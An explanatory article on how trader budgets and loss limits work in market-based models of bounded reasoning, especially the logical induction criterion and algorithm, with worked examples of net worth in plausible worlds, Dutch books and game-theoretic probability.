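# Trader budgets and wealth constraints in market-based models of bounded reasoning

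## What is a market of traders inside a reasoner, and what is a budget?

Market-based models of bounded reasoning describe how a reasoner with limited computing time can hold sensible degrees of belief about questions it has not yet worked out. The reasoner runs a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on whether sentences are true. Each trader has a limited amount of money, called its budget, and the price of a bet on a sentence serves as the reasoner's probability for that sentence. The models address a gap in probability theory that the statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950.

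### The problem of logical omniscience

A person may not know what a computer will print because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. Or she may know the program and the input but not have done the calculation, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to separate empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove, from logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can remove. Probability theory handles empirical uncertainty well but has no tools for logical uncertainty.

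Under a basic rule of probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so B must have probability zero. A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit would naturally give B a probability of 10%, but that breaks the rule whether B is true or false.

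Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In the usual formal models of knowledge, as Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, agents know every tautology and every logical consequence of what they know. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π and would first have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, argued that this difficulty is entirely general, because the theory of personal probability requires as much confidence in a conclusion as in the evidence that entails it. In Savage's example, a method is known but costs too much. In other cases, nobody knows a method for finding out whether the conclusion follows, or someone does but the person making the decision can't access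 it.

Faster computers would not close the gap, because no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

The gap also matters for action. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options: one pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The only recommendation under standard Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but that calculation is almost certainly infeasible. If no feasible method predicts such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is the 0.6, and a theory of bounded reasoning should explain why.

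Several authors have proposed, in different versions, suspending the rule about implications until somebody has proved the implication. This only determines which beliefs the reasoner may hold. Before the proof arrives, 10% and 99% are equally permissible for the claim about the digit, although 99% is clearly worse.

Betting helps explain what is wrong with the 99%. The traditional argument for the laws of probability concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together lose it money however things turn out. The original argument sets a standard that no bounded reasoner can meet. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book with just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. For example, someone who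 has computed the digit and found a 7 can pay 10 cents for a contract that is certain to be worth a dollar. A bounded reasoner can't rule out such losses, but it might rule out losing this way endlessly to a bettor with modest computing power and a limited amount of money to lose.

### Shares, prices and traders

The traders buy and sell shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a sentence is 70% likely to be true should be willing to buy a share for less than 70 cents or sell one for more, so a price of 70 cents can stand for a probability of 70%. Prediction markets on elections use the same kind of contract, but here the contracts are about mathematical claims and the outputs of programs, and the traders are all programs.

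Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as someone filling in a very large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column of prices each day. The prices record what the reasoner already believes, separately from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but have to stop and count to tell whether a sum of about fifteen ones is.

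A deductive process runs alongside the spreadsheet. It is a slow source of proved sentences that adds a finite batch each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A reasoner that only copied this list would make no mistakes, but it would add nothing to what was already proved. The aim is to give theorems high prices long before their proofs appear.

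A trader is a program that takes the day and the price history as input and outputs buy and sell orders. *Logical Induction* gives a simple example, a trader that compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the price difference. If the sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of the first for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of the second for 5. The two holdings cancel whether or not the sentence is true, so the trader gains a cent from the inconsistency in the prices without proving anything about the sentence.

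The market maker, the procedure that sets the day's prices, takes the other side of each of these trades. It must buy and sell at the same prices, so every order is worth exactly zero at those prices when the trade is made. A trader gains only if later proofs or later prices show that the valuation was off. In logical induction, the market maker works out in advance how the traders would respond to any prices it might set. The market is inside the reasoner in the sense that the reasoner simulates the traders and adopts the resulting prices.

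### Net worth, budgets and settlement

Judging a trader's performance means valuing its shares while most sentences are still undecided, so the shares get a separate value in each plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not") and agrees with everything the deductive process has proved so far. A world in which some digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 stays plausible until the process proves something that excludes it. The requirement is weak because a limited reasoner cannot tell whether a world is consistent with all of arithmetic, but it can check the rules of propositional logic for any finite set of sentences by running through the cases.

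A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. In another example from *Logical Induction*, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each. It also sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for 98 cents because it considers the price too high. A trader that sells a share it does not own receives the cash now and owes a dollar if the sentence is true. This trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so its cash stands at −$2.47.

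Suppose that the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2 but has not decided Goldbach's conjecture. Only two cases then remain for this portfolio, and the trader has made money in both. In a plausible world where the conjecture is false, the four shares are worth $4, the trader owes nothing, and its net worth is $1.53. In a plausible world where the conjecture is true, the trader owes a dollar and its net worth is 53 cents.

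Had the trader placed the same order a little earlier, before the process had proved that 1 + 1 = 2, two further cases would have counted:

| Plausible world | Cash | Shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach false | −$2.47 | +$4.00 | +$1.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach true | −$2.47 | +$3.00 | +$0.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach false | −$2.47 | −$3.00 | −$5.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach true | −$2.47 | −$4.00 | −$6.47 |

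Simple addition rules out the last two rows, but nothing on the list of proved sentences excludes them yet. They matter because the models define a trader's budget as the most it may lose in the plausible world that is worst for it. Before the proof, this order needs a budget of $6.47, so a trader with $5 would have to place a smaller order. Afterward, the same order at the same prices needs no budget, though only the list of proved sentences has changed.

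A bet settles when it has the same value in every plausible world, and the trader can then use the money tied up in it again. Once the process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the arithmetic part of the order has settled at a profit of 55 cents. The Goldbach part is still unsettled. It will either gain 98 cents or lose 2 cents, and the trader has to keep those 2 cents in reserve until a proof or a refutation appears. For a claim about a remote digit of π, the wait could be extremely long. If neither a sentence nor its negation has a proof, a bet on that sentence alone never settles.

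Shares are valued in plausible worlds. In each such world, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so the prices of the two shares should add up to a dollar. Paying out a dollar only when a proof appears would be simpler, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the price of a sentence would then measure whether it is provable rather than whether it is true. If neither the sentence nor its negation has a proof, both shares would be worthless and their prices ought to fall to zero.

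It also means that a trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever decide. Suppose A and B are two such sentences, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. At first there is a plausible world in which both are false and the trader is down $5. Then the deductive process proves "A or B", which rules out that world. In the remaining worlds, the portfolio is worth a net $5 if one sentence is true, or $15 if both are. If the process then proves that A and B are not both true, the portfolio is worth a net $5 in every remaining world. It has settled, although neither sentence has been proved.

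### Three jobs for money

Three lines of work use such markets. Logical induction, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, requires daily prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit, meaning roughly that no such trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. Prediction-market models of belief, such as the one in Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock's *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), describe the price that results when every trader has a fixed opinion and stakes a calculated part of its wealth on it. In bounded inductive rationality, the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, traders bid at auction for the right to make the reasoner's next decision, and there are no prices on sentences.

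Money has three functions in these theories, and they are easy to confuse. One is to cap losses, as the budget did in the Goldbach example. Research on ordinary prediction markets uses the same device. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) adopts a "natural budget constraint" from Lance Fortnow and Rahul Sami, under which a trader's loss may not exceed its budget in any outcome. Outcomes here play the role of plausible worlds.

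A budget also determines how much weight a trader's opinion gets. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if the traders are Kelly bettors, which size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the market price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If one trader holds three quarters of the money and gives an event an 80% probability, and another holds the rest and gives it 40%, the price is 70 cents.

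A trader's wealth can also record how accurate its past predictions were. If the event in this example happens, the first trader's share of the wealth rises from 75% to about 86%, and the price on the next question of the same sort is about 74 cents if both opinions stay the same. If the event doesn't happen, the two traders end up with equal wealth and the next price is 60 cents. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers if each trader's starting share of the wealth is treated as the prior probability that the trader is right. In the model of *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), where each trader follows a fixed investment rule, the trader whose rule is uniquely closest to the true probabilities ends up with practically all the wealth in the long run.

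Different frameworks rely on different functions of the budget. Logical induction relies mainly on the cap, because its definition of exploitation refers to a limit on losses, not to a trader's share of total wealth. Its algorithm does give each trader a starting weight, but prices are not an average of the traders' opinions, since the traders, strictly speaking, place orders and have no opinions. In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader's wealth is both its weight and its record, and no separate cap is needed because a Kelly bettor who has any doubt never stakes everything.

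In bounded inductive rationality, a trader's wealth records its past performance and caps its bids, but the reasoner does not average the traders' estimates. The traders are hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis bids what it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. One that promises 0.9 but has a wealth of only 0.3 can bid 0.3, so it loses to one that promises 0.5 and has a wealth of 2. The reasoner then follows the winner's recommendation and expects a reward of 0.5. The losing bid has no effect on this estimate, whereas in a market of Kelly bettors even a trader with little wealth would move the price slightly. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so if the reward is 0.6, its wealth rises by 0.1. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, whatever its record, so that one that has run out of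 wealth can eventually bid again.

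## Why does exploitation require a limit on losses?

In logical induction, prices count as reasonable if no efficient trader can exploit them. To define exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues take a trader's net worth on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day, and put all these numbers into one set:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the cash and shares from the trader's order on day *i*, at that day's prices, and W(…) is their total value in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above.

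Bounded below means that the trader never loses more than some fixed amount, say $100, on any day in any plausible world. Not bounded above means that for any sum, the trader is up by more than that on some day in some plausible world. The world can be different for each sum, and the gain doesn't have to last.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its order for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

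The first example is a market in which "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 10. On day 9, the trader has nine shares and is down $4.50 in a plausible world where they are worthless. This is its largest possible loss, because from day 10 onward each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader is up $5 on day 10 and $50 on day 100, and its gains keep growing, so it exploits the market. If the proof took a million days, the trader would have to risk about $500,000, which is still a finite amount.

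A trader can also exploit the market by buying shares in sentences that are never proved. Suppose it can buy the $5 portfolio of shares in two undecidable sentences, A and B, every day at the same prices. Until the deductive process proves "A or B", the trader falls another $5 behind each day in the worlds where both sentences are false. The proof rules out those worlds, so the trader is then at least $5 ahead for every day it has traded, even though no share ever pays out.

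An ordinary betting argument would not reach this conclusion. According to the forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, if some bets may never be decided, the argument supports only "sub-additive" beliefs, where the probabilities of the alternatives can add up to less than 1. Valuing shares in plausible worlds avoids this limitation.

### Betting without a limit

Without the lower bound, a trader could count as exploiting the market just by repeatedly buying shares of a sentence that the deductive process will never decide. Such a sentence always exists if the process works through the theorems of arithmetic. A trader that buys one share a day at 50 cents gains 50 cents a day in the worlds where the sentence is true, so its net worth has no upper bound, even though its trades use no information about whether the sentence is true. The same happens if it buys a share of a different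 undecided sentence each day, as long as the sentences are all true in some plausible world.

Without a limit on losses, every market would count as exploited, so no market could meet the criterion. If one trader buys a share of a sentence every day and another sells one, then at a price of *p* the buyer gains 1 − *p* in the worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains *p* in the worlds where it is false. These gains add up to a dollar a day, so at least one of the two traders must gain without limit, whatever the prices are.

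The lower bound on losses removes the problem when the price is 50 cents. After 1,000 days, the buyer is down $500 in the worlds where the sentence is false, and the seller is down $500 in the worlds where it is true, so no finite budget covers either trader's losses on all days.

The doubling strategy shows why the limit on losses matters even when every bet settles immediately. A gambler bets $1 on heads at even odds and doubles the stake after every loss. After ten tails in a row he has lost 1 + 2 + … + 512 = $1,023, and if the next toss is heads, his bet of $1,024 puts him $1 ahead. Then he starts again with $1. Since a fair coin always comes up heads eventually, his winnings grow without limit, even though 50 cents is the right price for a bet that pays $1 on heads.

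But he needs unlimited credit to do this. If he can lose at most $1,023, he has to stop after ten tails in a row. In each round, he then wins $1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses $1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so his expected profit is zero.

Suppose instead that the coin never lands tails more than ten times in a row. The gambler can then cover every bet with $2,047 and keep winning forever. In this case he does exploit the odds, because after ten tails the next toss is certain to be heads, so 50 cents is the wrong price.

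### From Dutch books to bankruptcy

Garrabrant and colleagues name Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration for the criterion. These arguments go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, they rest on a theorem that if someone's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the laws, no such set exists. Their proofs allow only a finite number of bets, which keeps the possible losses finite, so the classical argument needed no separate limit on losses.

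With infinitely many bets, it does need one. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses an example by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which someone accepts an endless series of bets on a fair coin. Each bet gains her £1 on average, but she ends up £1 down whatever happens. Her winnings and losses depend on when the first tails comes up:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Later bets | Total |
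|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +£3 | −£4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 2 | −£1 | +£12 | −£12 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |
| Toss 3 | −£1 | 0 | +£32 | −£32 | 0 | −£1 |
| Never | −£1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −£1 |

Her beliefs about the coin are consistent, so it would be odd to call her irrational for losing. But the bookmaker must be able to cover losses that have no upper limit. He may be down £3 after the first bet, £11 after the second and £31 after the third, and so on. The statistician David Freedman excluded such cases by requiring the running total of the bets to stay within one fixed limit, at every stage and in every outcome. Lopez-Wild argues that with a restriction of this kind, the Dutch book argument also works for infinitely many bets.

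A separate tradition starts from the bettor's wealth. Jean Ville's 1939 book brought martingales into probability theory. A martingale in this sense is the record of a bettor's capital when every bet is at fair odds. *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (Wang and Ramdas, 2024) starts from Ville's inequality, which applies to a bettor who never stakes more than he has. If the odds are fair, the probability that he ever multiplies his starting capital by *x* is at most 1/*x*. So someone who turns $1 into $20 has either been quite lucky or found something wrong with the odds.

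Without the rule against overspending, reaching $20 would not be evidence that the coin is unfair, because the doubling strategy eventually reaches $20 with any fair coin. Wang and Ramdas analyze the case where the bettor can borrow up to a limit. If he starts with $1 and his net wealth never falls below some floor N, the inequality holds for (wealth − N)/(1 − N). A bettor who is allowed to fall to −$99 would therefore have to reach $1,901 for his winnings to be as strong evidence as $20 is without borrowing. A lower floor makes any finite gain weaker evidence, but an unlimited gain is still evidence under any finite floor, so the definition of exploitation can require a limit without saying how large it is.

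Shafer (2007) bases probability on the principle that a betting strategy that doesn't risk bankruptcy will not multiply the bettor's capital by a large factor. In a talk, Shafer separates two ideas of fairness, which he associates with Pascal and Ville. Pascal's idea, the only one Dutch book arguments use, is that nobody can make money for sure. Ville's is that nobody gets rich without risking bankruptcy.

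In *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) use Ville's idea alone to analyze a fair-coin game. A player called Skeptic starts with $1. On each toss, he bets any amount at even odds, and then a second player, Reality, chooses heads or tails. Skeptic loses if his capital ever becomes negative. Otherwise, he wins if the proportion of heads converges to one half or his capital tends to infinity. Shafer and Vovk prove that Skeptic has a winning strategy.

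Skeptic divides his money into many accounts. One of them always bets a fixed fraction of its balance on heads, say 1%, and it grows without limit unless Reality eventually keeps the share of heads from going much above half. Other accounts bet smaller and smaller fractions, and a matching set bets on tails. Reality sees every bet before choosing, but she can keep Skeptic from becoming infinitely rich only if she produces heads half the time in the long run.

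The game uses only prices and a single sequence of outcomes, with no underlying probability distribution. That makes it a good model for mathematics, since the digits of π, for example, are not chosen at random. Shafer and Vovk note that letting Skeptic borrow up to a fixed amount would change nothing, because it has the same effect as giving him more money at the start.

In logical induction, the trader plays Skeptic's role and the deductive process supplies the outcomes. But many outcomes never arrive, so the trader's capital has to be calculated in every plausible world. The trader also has to be an efficient program.

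The criterion is more forgiving than the Dutch book test because only unlimited profits that an efficient program can make count. What counts as a sure loss can also vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical theorem depends on which truths the laws of probability require people to be certain of. If they need to be certain only of truths of propositional logic, they can obey the laws and still be sure to lose by betting against some other logical truth. Under the logical induction criterion, the truths that count are those of propositional logic and whatever the deductive process has proved so far, so the standard becomes stricter day by day.

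In another respect the criterion is stricter than a Dutch book test, because the profit does not have to be guaranteed. Suppose a sentence that nobody will ever prove or disprove costs 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half as much again each day after that. A trader that buys one share a day never spends more than $1. After 1,000 days it has 1,000 shares, each worth a dollar in the worlds where the sentence is true. The trader exploits the market even though no proof will ever show that the sentence is true. If a market cannot be exploited in this way, the price of a sentence with no refutation cannot converge to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

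### Why the limiting prices fail the test

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this extra strictness is excessive. It shows that any market whose prices never change fails the test, even if those prices are the ones a logical inductor converges to, which obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1.

The argument needs a tree of sentences that the deductive process never decides. Imagine an infinite string of zeros and ones about which nothing can be proved. Level 1 of the tree has two sentences, one for each possible first digit. Level 2 has four sentences for the first two digits, and level 10 has 1,024. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, and this much is provable, so the prices at each level must add up to $1. It follows that at least one sentence at level 10 costs less than a tenth of a cent.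 (A comment under the post points out that the arithmetical sentences it suggests for the tree are not all independent of each other, and proposes others.)

Each day the trader sells its shares and spends $1 on the next sentence in the tree. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and is never down more than $1. When it reaches the cheap sentence at level 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which puts it at least $1,023 ahead in the worlds where that sentence is true. At level 20 it is more than a million dollars ahead in some world. Its net worth is bounded below but not above, so it exploits the market.

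The limiting prices of a logical inductor are constant, so this trader exploits them too. They are uncomputable, but the definition of exploitation covers any sequence of prices. While a logical inductor is running, its prices keep moving, so the trader can't count on getting its dollar back. The post concludes that the criterion seems to restrict how the prices approach their limit rather than the limit itself.

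The post suggests two possible repairs. One is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if the worlds where they occur have positive measure, meaning a combined probability above zero. The post's example is the string that follows the cheapest branch at every level. Its price falls by at least half each time, so its probability is zero. If the prices are the limit of a logical inductor, such a string can't have a finite description either, because the price of any string that a program can generate stays above some positive number at every level.

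Game-theoretic probability gives a good reason to ignore gains in a single world like this. *A game-theoretic derivation of the √dt effect* (2018) quotes Shafer and Vovk's definition, in which an event has probability zero if, for any sum K, a bettor who starts with $1 can reach K if the event happens, without risking bankruptcy. For example, someone who stakes everything on heads at each toss becomes infinitely rich if the coin never lands tails, but that doesn't make the odds unfair. In a coin game, though, only one sequence happens. Undecidable sentences are never settled in this way, and the criterion counts the gains in every plausible world.

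The repair, taken literally, doesn't stop the trader. Suppose all the sentences at each level cost the same. In each world, exactly one sentence at each level is true, and the trader holds that sentence for one day. The trader spends 1,024 days on level 10, and is $1,023 ahead on one of them and down $1 on all the others. At level 11, it is $2,047 ahead for a day. Its net worth is therefore unbounded in every world, and the set of all worlds has probability one.

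The limiting prices of a logical inductor have the same weakness. A theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues implies that, for a string the axioms don't mention, these prices give each finite beginning at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have if its digits were chosen by coin flips. So the strings whose prices shrink to zero still have a positive probability together.

The other suggested repair is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity. This disqualifies the trader in the tree, which is down $1 on most days. But another trader sketched in the comment passes even this stricter test against constant prices. It looks for a sentence that costs at most 50 cents, then a second whose conjunction with the first costs at most 25 cents, then a third whose conjunction with the first two costs at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends 50 cents on the first sentence, 25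 cents on the conjunction of the first two, and half as much at each further step, so it buys at least one share each time and spends less than $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, its net worth rises with each purchase and never falls back.

Shafer and Vovk had used a similar method for coin games to turn any strategy with unbounded capital into one whose capital tends to infinity. The bettor starts with a dollar, puts half of it in one account and stops betting from that account once it has roughly doubled, puts a quarter in another and stops once it has roughly quadrupled, and so on. Each stopped account keeps about a dollar.

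The two repairs work when combined. If prices are constant and obey the laws of probability, a trader's probability-weighted average net worth across all worlds is zero on any given day. A trader that can lose at most $1 can therefore be $1,023 ahead only in worlds with a total probability of 1/1,024 or less. The trader in the tree gets around this limit by being rich in different worlds on different days. For its net worth to tend to infinity, it would have to stay rich in the same worlds, and the probability of those worlds is zero. The trader in the comment also fails the combined test, because the probability that all its sentences are true is zero.

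However, this calculation takes the probabilities of the worlds from the market's own prices. If a market priced an undecidable sentence at zero, the worlds where the sentence is true would also have probability zero, and a trader that collected the free shares would not count as exploiting the market. That would permit the dogmatism that the original criterion excludes. To exclude it, the measure would have to come from a source other than the market's prices, or a separate rule would have to require non-dogmatism. The post does not resolve this and specifies only "some appropriate measure on worlds".

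Researchers who have since worked on the problem describe a weaker, still unpublished criterion, under which a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money. Constant prices can satisfy this criterion. They also report that the two criteria coincide for a pricing procedure that has to work with every deductive process, possibly under further technical conditions. If that is right, the original definition is too strict about what prices are allowed in the limit, but relaxing it would not admit any new general-purpose algorithms.

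## How does the logical induction algorithm enforce budgets?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates efficient traders, adding one more to the market each day. A procedure called Budgeter gives each trader a budget so that the losses of bad traders can't cancel out the profits of good ones. TradingFirm then adds all their orders together, and MarketMaker sets the day's prices so that this combined order can gain almost nothing.

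### Why orders must be continuous

The market maker sets prices in response to the orders, but the orders depend on the prices. Each trader therefore submits a formula that gives the size of its order at any prices the market maker might set, rather than a fixed order such as "buy two shares". The formula can use past and current prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and division by numbers that are at least 1. These formulas are continuous, so a small change in price never makes the order jump.

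If a trader's order could change abruptly as the price changed, there might be no suitable price. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At a price of 40 cents, the sentence is true and the trader gains 60 cents. At a price of 60 cents, the sentence is false and the trader keeps the 60 cents it received. The trader makes at least 50 cents at every price.

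The trader would cause the same problem if the sentence were not self-referential. The market maker doesn't have access to the sentence's truth value, so it has to limit the trader's gain whether the sentence is true or false. At a price below 50 cents, the trader gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true. At a price of 50 cents or above, it gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false.

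A continuous order can't switch from buying to selling without passing through zero. Suppose the trader buys one share at 49 cents, sells one at 51 cents and changes its order steadily in between. It then places no order at 50 cents, and the market maker can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can see prices. They also prove that if a new self-referential sentence of this type comes up each day, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents.

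### MarketMaker: prices that leave nothing to gain

To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. For each sentence, the rule adds the number of shares the trader would buy to the current price, or subtracts the number it would sell. If the result is above $1 or below zero, the rule moves it back to the nearest limit:

new price = max(0, min(1, price + shares ordered at that price))

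The rule adds a number of shares to a price, a step described in the paper as odd, but it only has to move prices in the right direction. Under Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that maps a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it is. Here, the cube contains every possible list of prices for the sentences that the trader might trade. At a fixed point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1 and sells one only if its price is zero, so neither trade can make money in any world.

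Suppose a trader orders 10 × (0.70 − *p*) shares at a price of *p* dollars. It buys one share at 60 cents and sells one at 80 cents. The fixed point is 70 cents, where it orders nothing. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't necessarily reach this price. Starting from 60 cents, the rule moves the price to $1. The trader then sells three shares, which moves the price to zero. At zero it buys seven shares, which moves the price back to $1, and the cycle repeats. IssaRice's *Logical inductor construction* describes a similar loop for a rule that moves prices in fixed steps.

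MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. On day *n*, it goes through all possible lists of rational prices until it reaches one at which the day's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. For each list, it checks every combination of true and false for the sentences traded. With 20 sentences, that is more than a million combinations per list.

The tolerance is about 3.1 cents on day 5. In the example, a price of 69 cents would pass, because the trader would buy a tenth of a share and gain at most 3.1 cents. On day 6 the tolerance is half as large, so 69 cents would fail but 69.5 cents would pass. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, summarises the condition as requiring the trader to buy only at prices within 2⁻ⁿ of $1 and sell only at prices within 2⁻ⁿ of zero. The example shows that this is too strict, because the algorithm limits the gain and so allows a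 price of 69 cents if the order is small enough.

The tolerance is 50 cents on day 1 and halves each day after that, so the tolerances always add up to less than $1. A trader that faces MarketMaker alone can therefore never gain a full dollar, however long it trades and whichever sentences are true, but its losses have no such limit.

### Budgeter: one reduced order, then none

MarketMaker can handle only one trader at a time, so the algorithm has to combine many traders into one. Adding their orders wouldn't work. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined net worth never changes, so MarketMaker would allow prices that the first trader is exploiting.

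Budgeter prevents this by limiting how much each trader can lose. It takes a trader and a budget of *b* dollars and produces a copy of the trader that stays within the budget. Let Tᵢ be the original trader's order on day *i*, and let W(…) be the value of a set of orders in world W. The copy's order on day *n* follows two rules:

- If W(T₁ + … + Tₘ) ≤ −b on some earlier day *m*, in some world W that was plausible on day *m*, the copy orders nothing.
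- Otherwise, the copy orders Tₙ multiplied by the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible on day *n*, of 1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁))).

The expression b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) is the money the trader has left in world W, and −W(Tₙ) is what the new order would lose there. If the trader can cover the loss in every plausible world, the multiplier is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the copy places the largest fraction of the order whose loss it can cover in every plausible world.

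Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 buys one and a half shares of a sentence A at 40 cents each. In the worlds where A is false, the trader has lost 60 cents and has 40 cents left. The next day, A still costs 40 cents and the trader orders two more shares, which would lose another 80 cents in those worlds. This is twice the 40 cents it has left, so Budgeter halves the order.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Net worth if A is false | Net worth if A is true |
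|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trader | 1.5 shares for $0.60 | 2 shares for $0.80 | −$1.40 | +$2.10 |
| Copy with $1 budget | 1.5 shares for $0.60 | 1 share for $0.40 | −$1.00 | +$1.50 |

The world that limits an order can depend on the order as well as on the trader's record. In an example from IssaRice, a trader has $10 left, and its next order would lose $30 according to one person and $50 according to another. If the trader can't tell who is right, it has to cut its order to a fifth of its size. Past profits let the trader risk more, but only in the worlds where it has made them. A trader that has a budget of $1 and is $9 ahead in every plausible world can risk $10 on its next order. If it has instead broken even in some of those worlds, it can risk only $1 in them.

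Under the first rule, the copy stops trading permanently once the original trader has overspent in any world that was plausible at the time. The original's losses include those from the part of the order that the copy didn't place. After day 2, the original is down $1.40 in the worlds where A is false, which is more than the $1 budget, so the copy makes no trades from day 3 on.

Suppose the deductive process proves A on day 3. The worlds where the copy had lost its dollar are no longer plausible, and the copy is $1.50 ahead in every world that remains. It keeps its shares and its profit, but it still can't trade again, because the first rule depends on which worlds were plausible on day 2, and a later proof doesn't change that.

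The same reasoning applies to every order that Budgeter reduces. Budgeter reduces an order only if the full order would take the original trader below −b in some plausible world, and this is enough to trigger the first rule the next day. So each copy follows its original exactly until the original overspends. The copy then places one reduced order and stops trading for good. The example therefore shows that the first rule stops copies in ordinary cases. IssaRice asks whether the rule is ever triggered and suggests that it may only be there to keep the formula well defined. It does that too, since the money left in the formula could otherwise be zero or negative.

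A more lenient rule could check the copy's own net worth each day and let it trade again after a proof in its favor. Garrabrant and colleagues don't need this rule because their proof requires only that if a trader exploits the market, at least one of its budgeted copies does too. A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a copy with a budget larger than that amount always makes the same trades at full size.

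### TradingFirm: how much each copy counts

There is no way to know in advance how large a budget a trader will need, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. Its combined order is a weighted sum of the copies' orders, in which the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2^(−k−b).

The first step is to list all efficient traders. No general test can determine whether a program always finishes within a polynomial time limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues pair every program with every such limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid order when its time is up, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader then appears in the list, usually many times.

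Trader *k* starts trading on day *k*, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Each has infinitely many copies with different budgets, but the algorithm can calculate an amount larger than any active trader could have lost so far. For each trader, all copies with budgets above that amount place the same order as the original, so the algorithm can add up their weights and treat them as one copy.

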